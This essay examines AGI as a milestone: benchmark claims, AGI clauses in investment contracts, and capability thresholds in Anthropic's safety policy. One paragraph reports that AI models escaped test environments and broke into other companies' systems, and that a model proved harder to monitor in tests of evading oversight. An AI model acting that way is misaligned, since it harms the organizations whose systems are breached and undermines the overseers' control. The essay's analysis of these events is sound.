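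Nvidia produced an even larger change with a competitor's model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. 新智元's *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* (2026) reports that Nvidia's software raised the model's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games from 30.16% to 100% without altering the model. The software gave the model a lasting memory and added a supervisor that pushed it toward a new strategy whenever it kept repeating itself. François Chollet, who created the benchmark, replied that a perfect score on the public demonstration games was not a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

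Whether such help should count depends on the claim. The higher score is the relevant one for the product as a whole, because customers buy the model and its software together, and people also do better when they can remember what they tried a minute ago. But a test of whether the *model* has become more general should give every model the same software, which makes 62.7% the relevant score.

Neither score establishes AGI. ARC Prize found that Astra needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but said "we are not claiming that it is AGI". Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age that the test covers only "fluid intelligence and adaptive efficiency". He is confident that someone will find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. Requiring AGI to have no such failures is a demanding standard, since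 a single one would disqualify a system that could do most people's jobs. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, objects that a truly intelligent system should be able to learn from far less text than these models do.

### Whether AGI is a milestone at all

In May 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued in their newsletter AI Snake Oil that a company's claim to have built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. OpenAI's model o3 had just come out, and the economist Tyler Cowen was among those calling it AGI. Events since then have supported some of the premises of their argument more than others.

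They begin from the premise that no level of ability stands out as the start of AGI, so nobody can observe its arrival. They divide definitions into three kinds and reject each for their purposes:

- Definitions based on effects, like the charter's, describe the state of the world. A laboratory can't test for them in advance.
- Definitions based on a system's inner workings, such as whether it truly understands, are very hard to check.
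- Definitions based on benchmark scores encourage companies to build systems that pass the tests without being useful.

The disagreement over Astra strongly supports this premise, much of which OpenAI had already accepted. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless* reports that the company used to see AGI as a "discontinuous moment", but in March 2025 described the first AGI as one point in "a series of systems of increasing usefulness". Brockman expected that people would look back in a couple of years and settle the date, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's view that people can identify AGI only in hindsight.

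Anthropic's recent sales growth is a reason to doubt Narayanan and Kapoor's next premise, that AI's economic effects will take decades. According to 钛媒体, the company's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $65 billion by the end of July 2026, doubling about every two and a half months. But sales measure adoption rather than what customers gained from it, and $65 billion is still less than 0.1% of the world economy.

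Astra's ability to operate ordinary software may weaken the premise further. AI Snake Oil said that nobody had released a useful AI agent for even a seemingly trivial task like booking travel, and argued that developers would have to make AI useful one field at a time. In OpenAI's demonstration video, Astra booked a tennis court while doing other work. According to 卜, Brockman describes it as close to a universal connector, because companies no longer need to write a separate link between the AI and each program. If that works in practice, it would remove one cause of delay from many industries at once. But Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, which suggests that it still fails often enough to need checking.

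Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no country will keep a lead in AI for long, because knowledge of how to build models spreads quickly. The events around Astra fit this argument for companies, since Anthropic, Meta and Google all announced updates to their leading models in the same week. They are weaker evidence about countries, because all four companies are American.

They also distinguish capability, which is what a system can do, from power, which is what people allow it to do. They argue that people can control a very capable system by limiting its access and supervising it. Events have challenged this premise more than the others. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own models had entered other organizations' systems during tests. The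 models gained this access through their capability, without anyone granting it, so capability and power are harder to separate than the argument requires.

These test environments were arguably badly built, a problem people can fix, and Brockman has admitted that OpenAI's was flawed. OpenAI also delayed Astra and paused some of its training, which fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that companies will have reasons to avoid careless releases. But supervision is getting harder. OpenAI acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight, and called the decline serious.

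Their final premise is that AGI wouldn't quickly lead to superintelligence, because research also depends on real-world data, computing budgets and researchers' willingness to try unpopular ideas. OpenAI said that, for the first time at the company, other models had a significant role in supervising the training of a model, Astra. Estimates of the speed-up from AI at Anthropic were also rising in the autumn. These developments make self-improvement more plausible, but faster research is still far from unlimited acceleration.

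The conclusion that nobody needs to act on a declaration of AGI held up well in September, partly because OpenAI and Microsoft had already changed their contract. Under the earlier version, so much depended on a declaration that making one would have had large financial consequences, even if the model had been the same.

### More specific milestones

Helen Toner proposes replacing AGI with whatever the speaker actually has in mind. People who use the term to predict a sudden change could name the development that they expect to cause it:

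| Milestone | Why it might matter |
|---|---|
| Fully automated AI research | It could lead to an intelligence explosion |
| AI as adaptable as people | Displaced workers might have no new jobs to move to |
| Self-sufficient AI | It could survive without people |
| AI that is conscious or otherwise deserves moral consideration | People would have to treat it differently |

Others only want to say that AI will become much better than it is now, and Toner suggests they say so. For people who expect a radical transformation, Toner recommends vivid milestones, such as civilization's energy output growing tenfold every year.

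More specific names would have improved the discussion of Astra. Whether the model has automated AI research is a clearer question than whether it is AGI, and people would prepare differently for automated research than for a conscious model. But a more specific name doesn't guarantee clear criteria for deciding whether the technology has arrived. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have set a goal of building a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028, and they plan to "define what that means" when the time comes, according to The Decoder. Whether a model is "as adaptable as people" would be at least as hard to judge.

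Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, kept the term AGI but made it a matter of degree. A system is a *t*-AGI if it beats most human experts on most cognitive tasks when the experts get time *t* per task. A one-minute AGI has to answer questions about a short passage of text, a one-hour AGI has to diagnose patients or write a short article, and a one-month AGI has to supervise a large project. In 2023 Ngo thought existing systems were one-second AGIs, close to becoming one-minute AGIs and a couple of years from becoming one-hour AGIs. Ngo also extended the scale to groups, with a superintelligence outperforming eight billion people working together for a year.

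The scale resembles METR's time horizon but is much harder to score well on. A 27-hour AGI would have to beat most experts on most kinds of mental work, while a 27-hour time horizon only requires succeeding at half of the software tasks of that length. If horizons for operating a computer were still 40 to 100 times shorter than for programming, as METR found in 2025, 27 hours of programming would correspond to 16 to 40 minutes of computer operation. Astra has probably narrowed the gap, but it is unclear by how much.

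Ngo's scale still contains two thresholds, "most tasks" and "most experts", and someone has to choose the tasks, but it makes forecasts easier to check. In 2023 Ngo thought it more likely than not that by the end of 2025 AI would beat anyone at any computer task a typical office worker can do in ten minutes. At the end of 2025, the best score on the original OSWorld test was 72.6%. Models were still failing some fairly short tasks, so the prediction was too early.

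### The case for keeping the concept

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared pursuing AGI to driving to the Bay Area, a destination that is clear from far away but vague on arrival. Someone leaving New York can plan most of the route without choosing between Oakland and San Jose. The driver needs a more exact address near the end, but that doesn't make the original plan a mistake. Toner largely agrees about the past, since the term once usefully distinguished general systems from narrow ones that read zip codes or detected fraud. They differ mainly in emphasis, with Irving defending the use of a vague goal from a distance and Toner concerned with what to say now that AI is so close to it.

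The comparison doesn't show that anything special happens on arrival. The best argument that something does is the one about fully automated AI research. Suppose people do all the work in a research project, and then AI takes over a share *a* of it and finishes that share in almost no time. If only the people's remaining work takes time, the project runs 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. If a fifth of the original time went on computer experiments that AI can't shorten, the speed-up is instead 1/(0.2 + 0.8(1 − *a*)).

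| Share of people's work done by AI | Speed-up without experiments | Speed-up with experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 1.7 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 3.6 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 4.8 times |
| 100% | No limit | 5 times |

Without the experiments, automating the last 1% of the work would speed up research more than automating all the rest, so gradual automation would end in a sudden change. With them, going from 90% to full automation makes research only about 40% faster. People who disagree about whether to expect a phase change could therefore agree about how quickly AI is taking over research, and differ only on how much of the remaining time it can eliminate. Better AI might need fewer experiments, which would raise the fivefold limit on the speedup, while a shortage of processors would lower it.

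Narayanan and Kapoor accept that they could be wrong about self-improvement and favor early warning systems for it. They add that AGI could arrive long before or long after self-improvement, depending on the definition of AGI. A company watching for self-improvement would learn more from measuring how long its researchers wait for experiments than from deciding whether Astra is AGI.

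## Investment contracts that depend on a milestone

Until April 2026, OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft a share of its revenue by declaring that it had built AGI, if a panel of experts agreed. That share was about 20%, according to Reuters' *OpenAI’s AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract*. The two companies then rewrote their contract, so Brockman's remarks in September did not end the payments. Amazon and SoftBank also made deals worth billions of dollars in which a payment depended on a technological milestone.

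### Why investors pay in stages

Investors often pay for a risky project in instalments and continue only if it makes progress, which economists call staged financing. Suppose a project costs $100 million, has a 20% chance of success and would be worth $300 million if it succeeded. An investor who pays everything at the start loses $40 million on average. If the investor instead pays $20 million for a trial that reveals whether the project will work, and pays the other $80 million only if the result is positive, the average gain is 0.2 × (300 − 80) − 20, or $24 million.

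This gain depends on a reliable test. If a share x of the projects that will fail can pass the trial anyway, the average gain in millions of dollars is

24 − 64x

which falls to zero when x is 37.5%. A vague milestone tends to raise x, because a founder who needs the money can argue for whichever interpretation the project satisfies.

Investors seem to understand this. Gompers (1995), in *Optimal Investment, Monitoring, and the Staging of Venture Capital*, studied 794 companies and found that investors checked progress more often where companies had few physical assets and spent heavily on research, which are the companies outsiders find hardest to judge. Kaplan and Strömberg (2003), in *Financial Contracting Theory Meets the Real World*, examined the contracts for 213 venture capital investments and found that investors often made their rights to money and control depend on outcomes both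 sides could observe, such as financial results or regulatory approval of a product.

*An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting* (Aghion and Bolton, 1992) helps explain why investment contracts depend on milestones. Two parties may care about something that no court could verify, such as whether a business has good prospects. Writing that into the contract would likely lead to arguments or renegotiation, so they choose a signal that a court could verify and that usually accompanies what they care about.

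Measurable milestones have a different weakness. *Stage Financing and the Role of Convertible Securities* (Cornelli and Yosha, 2003) uses a mathematical model to show that founders who need good short-term results to get their next payment have a reason to make those results look better than they are, even if this harms the project. The research therefore predicts that the parties will dispute and renegotiate vague milestones, and that founders will try to improve the number when a milestone is measurable.

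### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's announcement that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" and that Microsoft would be its preferred partner for selling them. OpenAI's charter already defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI had started as a nonprofit to make AGI benefit everyone, and limiting the license to pre-AGI technologies kept an investor from getting AGI itself. Reuters suggests Microsoft probably found this easy to concede at the time.

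The concession mattered more as the models improved and Microsoft's investment grew to $13 billion. OpenAI's board decided whether the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft could have lost access to the technology as soon as the board declared that it had, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*. OpenAI could therefore have ended Microsoft's rights by interpreting a term that nobody knew how to test.

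In 2023 OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a financial test for AGI. Willison quotes a December 2024 report by The Information that OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems with "the ability to generate" the maximum profits its earliest investors could receive, about $100 billion in total. Aghion and Bolton's theory predicts that companies will replace a condition nobody can measure, such as generality, with one that accountants can, such as profit. The test also protected Microsoft from losing the technology before OpenAI could pay its investors in full.

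It was a poor definition of AGI, though. A company could earn $100 billion from a narrow system that sold advertisements well, and might earn nothing from a fully general system that it gave away. The wording was also less exact than it looked, because a system can have the ability to generate $100 billion long before it has done so. Someone would have had to estimate the system's future profits to decide when it had that ability.

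The companies changed the process again in October 2025, requiring an independent panel of experts to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). Six months later, OpenAI (2026) announced terms that would last until fixed dates.

| What Microsoft received | October 2025 terms | April 2026 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Use of OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, even after AGI | Through 2032 |
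| Exclusive rights to the technology | Until AGI | None |
| Use of OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | No separate term announced |
| Share of OpenAI's revenue | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |

Under the October terms, OpenAI would have gained a good deal from a successful declaration. For every $10 billion of revenue, it would have kept about $2 billion that otherwise went to Microsoft. It could also have sold direct access to its models through other companies' clouds. If the panel agreed before the end of 2030, OpenAI would also have regained sole use of its research methods.

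Microsoft would have lost the same payments, but as the owner of about 27% of OpenAI, it would have shared in the savings. Ignoring taxes, each dollar OpenAI kept would have cost Microsoft about 73 cents. Microsoft would still have had the models through 2032, and OpenAI had promised to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business.

The two chief executives' public definitions of AGI matched their companies' interests. According to Reuters, Altman said on a podcast in late 2025 that "we built AGI", while Microsoft's Satya Nadella dismissed such milestones as "senseless benchmark hacking" and said the real test would be 10% growth in the world economy. That is several times the usual rate, so Microsoft would have kept its rights for a long time under Nadella's standard. But OpenAI never formally declared that it had reached AGI. It may have doubted that the panel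 would agree, or preferred to negotiate with a partner it still needed.

Because the panel would decide, OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights alone, and Microsoft could not keep them simply by disagreeing. But the announcement did not specify who would choose the experts or what test they would apply. In February 2026, the two companies confirmed in a joint statement that their "contractual definition of AGI" had not changed (Microsoft, 2026), but neither published it. The panel would have needed to forecast OpenAI's earnings if the definition was still the profit test, or to decide what "most economically valuable work" covers if it was the charter's definition.

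An outsider predicting the outcome would have had to forecast the experts' opinion as well as the technology, as with the survey questions that rely on a judge. The outcome also depended on whether OpenAI declared AGI, because the panel's role was to verify OpenAI's declarations. The published terms gave Microsoft no way to start the process if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it, although Microsoft would rarely have wanted to.

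The dates probably reduced the potential for conflict more than the panel did, because they made less depend on whether AGI had been reached. Microsoft's access to the models through 2032 no longer depended on AGI, and its access to research methods would end by 2030 even if AGI had not been reached.

In April 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft removed most of what remained of the AGI clause. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison concluded from this phrase that the clause no longer applied, and the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* interprets it the same way. OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments early, but their total is now capped and it can sell its products on any cloud. Microsoft lost its exclusive license in a deal that prevents a declaration of AGI from stopping the payments and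 frees it from paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

This history fits the prediction that parties to a vague contract will renegotiate it. OpenAI and Microsoft changed the test, then who would judge it, and finally replaced the milestone with dates. But Microsoft would have had reasons to renegotiate even if everyone had agreed on what AGI meant, because OpenAI was changing its corporate structure in October 2025 and by February 2026 wanted to sell through Amazon.

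### Amazon and OpenAI

In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it had raised $110 billion, including $50 billion from Amazon. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, divides this into $15 billion due on March 31 and a separate commitment of $35 billion. The contract for the $35 billion, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), provided three routes to payment:

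- Amazon could buy some or all of the shares whenever it chose.
- If OpenAI gave notice that it was going public, Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares. The payment was due four weeks after the notice or five business days after OpenAI publicly filed its registration statement, whichever was later.
- If a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred, OpenAI had to notify Amazon within two business days, and Amazon had to buy all the remaining shares five business days after receiving the notice.

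Amazon redacted the definition of a Mandatory Funding Event, along with several other conditions for payment. The public text names no independent expert to decide whether the event has happened. OpenAI would announce it, and if Amazon disagreed, the dispute would go to a Delaware court without a jury. The commitment would expire at the end of 2028, or earlier if the two companies' collaboration agreement ended.

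While Amazon and OpenAI were still negotiating, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI going public or reaching AGI. It cited three people who had communicated with OpenAI's executives. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) later attributed the same claim to the Financial Times. But on the day the deal was announced, Altman told CNBC, "We’re not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause.

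Altman's remark does not settle whether Amazon's milestone was AGI. Under the Microsoft contract, some of Microsoft's rights ended at AGI. If Amazon's milestone was AGI, reaching it would have required Amazon to pay, and Altman could truthfully have said that the deal didn't stop there. Amazon has not disclosed the milestone. The reports may be correct, but the companies could also have changed the milestone before they signed.

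Amazon paid the full amount anyway, within about five months of signing. Its quarterly report of July 31, 2026 gives the payments, as described in PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI* and 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*:

| Period in 2026 | Amazon's payment |
|---|---|
| First quarter | $15 billion |
| Second quarter | $13.7 billion of the $35 billion |
| After June 30 | The remaining $21.3 billion |

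According to PYMNTS, Amazon gave no reason for paying the rest, and OpenAI had not gone public. Under the contract, either trigger would normally have required Amazon to buy all the remaining shares, though it could buy them in parts if the law temporarily prevented it from buying everything. The partial payment of $13.7 billion was therefore probably voluntary. The payment of $21.3 billion completed the purchase, so its size does not show whether the hidden milestone had triggered it.

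Other reporting suggests that neither trigger had occurred. 张's *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic* relays this from a Financial Times article of August 1. According to the article's unnamed sources, Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its Microsoft contract in April. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon partnership, and the new terms removed that obstacle by letting OpenAI use other clouds. On this account, the end of the AGI clause in the Microsoft contract helped release Amazon's money, and the milestone in Amazon's own deal played no part.

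The contract fixed Amazon's price at about $688 a share until the commitment expired, with adjustments for events such as stock splits, so Amazon did not need to pay early to secure it. By waiting, Amazon could have kept its cash and learned more about OpenAI. It may have paid early because it expected a stock offering to force the purchase soon, or because it wanted OpenAI to have more money to spend on computing. OpenAI had agreed to expand its contract with Amazon's cloud business by $100 billion over eight years, according to GeekWire, and to use large numbers of Amazon's Trainium chips.

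### Cruise's readiness for commercial deployment

In May 2018, SoftBank's Vision Fund made a similar promise to Cruise, General Motors' driverless car company. It agreed to invest $900 million when the deal closed and another $1.35 billion when Cruise's cars were "ready for commercial deployment". GM expected to launch a commercial service in 2019, so the second payment might have come soon. In its announcement, GM gave no test of readiness, such as a crash rate or a number of paid rides, and didn't name anyone to judge it.

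The phrase could have referred to several dates. Cruise abandoned the 2019 target that summer. In early February 2022 it opened driverless rides to members of the public in San Francisco and announced that SoftBank would now invest the $1.35 billion. The rides were free because Cruise did not receive permission to charge for driverless rides until June. On a strict reading, Cruise therefore announced the milestone four months before it had a commercial service, though a looser reading could count the milestone as met in February because the cars were ready and only the permit was missing.

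SoftBank never made the payment. In March 2022 GM bought SoftBank's stake for $2.1 billion, about 2.3 times the $900 million SoftBank had invested less than four years earlier. GM also invested the $1.35 billion in SoftBank's place. It said the purchase would simplify Cruise's ownership and give GM and Cruise more flexibility. No public evidence shows that SoftBank disputed Cruise's readiness, so the sale only weakly supports the prediction that vague milestones lead to conflict.

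Withholding the money protected SoftBank while Cruise was late, as staged financing is meant to do. But readiness to deploy was a poor sign of whether the business would succeed. In October 2023, a Cruise car struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits, and the company stopped driverless operations nationwide.

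GM ended its funding of Cruise's taxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on the company, equivalent to about a tenth of what the whole industry had spent by 2022. GM cited the time and money needed to expand the service and growing competition from other driverless taxis. It expected to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise had carried passengers without a driver, but this had not shown that it could do so safely across many cities or make a profit, so an investor who cared about either needed later milestones that tested it.

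GM's decision to stop did not depend on a published milestone either. As the majority owner, it could review the business each year and change its mind, using information about costs and accidents that no one had thought to include in the 2018 agreement. An owner with that much control needs a written trigger less than an outside investor does.

### Targets that people can count

Other industries have replaced vague triggers with measurements. Reuters gives the example of catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a disaster such as a hurricane occurs. After a 2008 hurricane, a reinsurer and its bondholders fought in court for five years over what a bond covered. Newer bonds often use an easily observed trigger, such as the wind speed at a named place. Companies that buy experimental drugs similarly promise extra payments if the US Food and Drug Administration approves the drug by a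 certain date.

These triggers reduce arguments about whether to pay, but the payout may not match the damage. A hurricane may destroy a city while the wind at the chosen weather station stays just below the limit. An insurer that issues such a bond accepts the risk of not being paid in return for a quick answer. The $100 billion profit test involved the same trade-off, although profits were a much less direct sign of AGI than wind speed is of storm damage.

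Tesla used counted targets in the pay award that its shareholders approved for Elon Musk in November 2025. It has twelve portions of shares, and to earn each one Musk has to meet a target for Tesla's market value and another for its operations. The operational targets include:

- one million robotaxis in commercial operation
- 10 million active subscriptions to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's driving software
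- 20 million vehicles delivered
- one million humanoid robots delivered

Other milestones are profit targets. Tesla's board, which is not an independent judge, decides whether Musk has met the targets. But it has far less to interpret than a panel asked whether a machine is generally intelligent.

A count also allows a forecast. Tesla reported about 1.1 million active Full Self-Driving subscriptions at the end of 2025. Reaching 10 million takes log2(10/1.1), or about 3.2 doublings. Tesla would get there around mid-2032 if subscriptions doubled every two years, or around early 2029 if they doubled every year. Shareholders can check this trend each quarter, whereas SoftBank's public agreement included no comparable measure that outsiders could use to judge how close Cruise was to being ready.

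The subscription target is exact, but it doesn't measure how well the cars drive. The award defines Full Self-Driving loosely enough to include software that drives only under certain conditions, and customers already subscribe to a version they must supervise. Tesla could therefore reach 10 million subscriptions without selling a single Level 4 car or delivering the autonomy that Musk promised in his earlier forecasts.

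Cornelli and Yosha's model suggests that Tesla will be tempted to raise the count in ways that do little for the business. In January 2026 Musk announced that Tesla would stop selling the software for a single payment and offer it only by subscription. A monthly fee makes the software cheaper to try and could increase the number of users. Subscriptions may also be a better way to sell software, so the change doesn't prove that the pay award influenced the decision.

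The market value targets, which rise from $2 trillion to $8.5 trillion, limit this temptation. If Tesla nearly gave the software away to reach 10 million subscriptions, Musk would still get no shares unless investors also valued the company highly enough. The safeguard is imperfect because share prices can rise on hopes that later prove false, and Musk's predictions may encourage those hopes.

### Whether the milestones changed the investment

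The prediction about vague milestones best fits Microsoft and OpenAI, who repeatedly renegotiated what AGI would mean for their contract. It fits Cruise less well, since SoftBank sold its stake soon after Cruise announced that the payment was coming. Amazon's deal doesn't test the prediction, because the unredacted contract may define the milestone precisely. There is also no fair comparison with measurable milestones yet, because Musk's pay award runs for ten years and, unlike an investor, he runs the company whose shares he would receive.

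The public record doesn't show an investor in any of the three deals paying because a technology had reached its milestone. Microsoft's share of revenue now depends on a date and a cap, Amazon probably paid by choice, and GM paid in SoftBank's place. The milestones still affected the bargaining. Microsoft had a reason to seek fixed dates as long as a declaration that the milestone had been reached could cost it money, and SoftBank was able to hold back 60% of its promised investment for almost four years.

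It is harder to tell whether a milestone increased the amount investors promised. SoftBank might have offered less than $2.25 billion if it had needed to pay everything in 2018, and Amazon might have offered less than $50 billion without the right to wait. Testing this would require similar deals without milestones, and deals of this size are rare. The conditions clearly made the announced totals larger than the money immediately available. Of the $110 billion OpenAI announced in February 2026, at least $35 billion, nearly a third, was money Amazon did not yet have to pay.

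## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Several AI companies have made if-then commitments, which require particular safeguards once tests show that a model has a certain dangerous ability. The level of ability at which the safeguards are required is called a *capability threshold*. The same company usually sets the threshold, runs the tests and judges the result, whereas Microsoft could dispute OpenAI's opinion about whether AGI had arrived.

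Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, according to Anthropic (2026). Anthropic's policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 was for more capable ones, such as models that could help people make biological weapons. Anthropic left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

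It hoped that the thresholds would make its staff build safeguards in time and that other companies would copy the policy. It also hoped that evidence that a model had crossed a threshold would persuade governments to act, since a single company probably could not put some of the later safeguards in place.

Anthropic also tried to make sure that no model would cross a threshold between two rounds of tests. It tested whenever *effective compute* (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) had grown fourfold, or after three months of other improvements. The tests were meant to give a warning at one sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. A model just below the warning level would therefore be at two thirds of that amount after fourfold growth.

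But Anthropic couldn't reliably measure a sixfold gap. In a 2024 review of its own compliance, it admitted that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the gap, and it dropped the number in version 2.0 of its policy. The new version required the company to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold, or else treat the model as having crossed it.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes a log of the revisions:

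| Version | In force from | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First thresholds and safety levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | New threshold for AI research; a positive case for safety instead of fixed tests |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | AI research threshold split in two; new threshold for help to state weapons programs |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to withstand sophisticated insiders |
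| 3.0 | February 2026 | Anthropic's own plans separated from its advice to the industry |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | AI research threshold reworded |
| 3.2 | April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, may request outside reviews |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons rewritten |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | AI research threshold reworded again |

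Version 3.4 was still current on December 2, 2026, when Anthropic last updated its policy page.

### Words that need judgment

The policy has two thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons with "serious potential for catastrophic damages". Anthropic gives an undergraduate science degree as an example of a basic background, but doesn't define "significantly" or "serious". Suppose 5% of such people would succeed at some dangerous step using only books and the internet, and 10% would succeed with the model's help. Careful readers could disagree about whether that help is significant, because the model doubles the success rate but 90% of people still fail.

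Anthropic made the higher threshold more specific in May 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a model met the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the new wording, a model meets it if it can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that is now the main obstacle to developing novel weapons. Footnotes describe a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs, which would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred specialists. They also lower the required damage to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse.

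Another footnote defines the baseline as a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Without a fixed year, each new model might seem to add little, because people could already get most of the same help from the previous one.

Anthropic worded its threshold for AI research three ways within five months of 2026. In February, the threshold was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either the growth in AI's abilities or the productivity of researchers. In April, Anthropic specified that it meant the growth in abilities.

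The two readings differ greatly. In Anthropic's example, computing and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Two normal years of progress in one year would multiply effective compute by 9 × 9, or 81. If computing still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) extends this reasoning to researchers. If their labor and the computing for their experiments contribute equally, tripling the pace of algorithmic progress takes about nine times as much labor. After accounting for ideas becoming harder to find, Cotra guesses that AI has to make researchers about ten times as productive to double overall progress. On the other reading of the February threshold, doubling their productivity would have been enough.

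In the July revision, Anthropic addressed a different ambiguity. Suppose a shortage of processors would have halved the pace of progress, but AI assistance brings it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would be without AI, but no faster than before. Anthropic decided this would not count as crossing the threshold, because the threshold should capture the start of rapid self-improvement, in which better AI speeds up research and produces still better AI.

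Under version 3.4, a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times their cost, would cross the threshold. Anthropic would also count it as crossed if progress sped up enough to meet all of these conditions:

- The company must "observe or expect" AI's overall abilities to improve at twice the normal rate.
- That rate must also be double the fastest pace the company sustained, over at least three generations of models, before AI contributed significantly.
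- It must be plausible that automation is a substantial cause.
- The trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

"Twice" is exact, but applying "expect", "plausible", "substantial" and "likely" requires judgment. Anthropic concedes in the revision log that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

### Quick tests and slow trials

Better wording would help only if tests could show whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low. But passing them isn't strong evidence of high risk either, because answering questions about laboratory work is easier than doing the work. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity".

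Anthropic's tests of AI research have the same problem. In the August 2026 edition of its *Risk Report* (2026), a regular assessment of its models' dangers, Anthropic became less confident that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Benzinga (2026) reports that this was because the company's most concrete tests had begun to "saturate" and no longer registered improvements.

A trial in which people do real laboratory work would be more informative. Anthropic has supported a large one, but the results were still ambiguous. One difficulty with any such trial is that small differences in success rates are hard to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 5% and 10% at the usual level of significance, researchers would need more than 400 people in each group. If the rates were 20% and 40%, about 80 people per group would be enough.

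The trials also take so long that Anthropic has more powerful models by the time they finish. Suppose that a trial lasts six months and the ability it measures doubles every 3.6 months, the recent rate for METR's time horizons. By the end, the newest model would be ahead of the tested one by a factor of

2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

Researchers would have to finish in about two months to keep the gap below 1.5. This is only an illustration, because nobody measures biological skill on METR's scale, and that skill may be growing faster or slower than software skill.

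A late trial result is more useful for confirming that models have crossed a threshold than for showing that they haven't. If a trial finds that an old model gives novices significant help, its more capable successors probably do too. But if it finds that the old model is harmless, that is only weak evidence that the new one is harmless.

### Acting before the answer

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for a new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model had crossed the biological threshold. The company couldn't rule this out, which was sufficient under the rule introduced in version 2.0.

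Anthropic was able to act because it had prepared, publishing plans in October 2024 for four layers of protection. The first controls who may use the model and on what terms. The second uses classifiers, smaller AI models that check requests and answers as they occur and block dangerous ones. The third examines conversations in more depth afterwards, and the fourth finds and fixes *jailbreaks*, ways of tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, although it might have built them anyway to protect its reputation.

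The company also narrowed one requirement in the same month. Version 2.2 no longer required ASL-3 security to stop sophisticated insiders, such as an employee working for a foreign government. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft. The argument is reasonable, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it well before the requirement took effect.

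Precaution made sense partly because the safeguards were affordable. If *p* is the chance that a model is dangerous, *H* is the harm the safeguards would prevent and *C* is their cost, they are worthwhile when *pH* is greater than *C*. When *C* is small, even a low *p* justifies them. At higher levels, a company could lose its whole business, because it would have to stop if it had to treat every uncertain crossing as real and could not build the safeguards. Anthropic cites a report by the research organization RAND on security strong enough to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. RAND considered such security "currently not possible" and thought it would probably require help from national security agencies.

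### What version 3.0 changed

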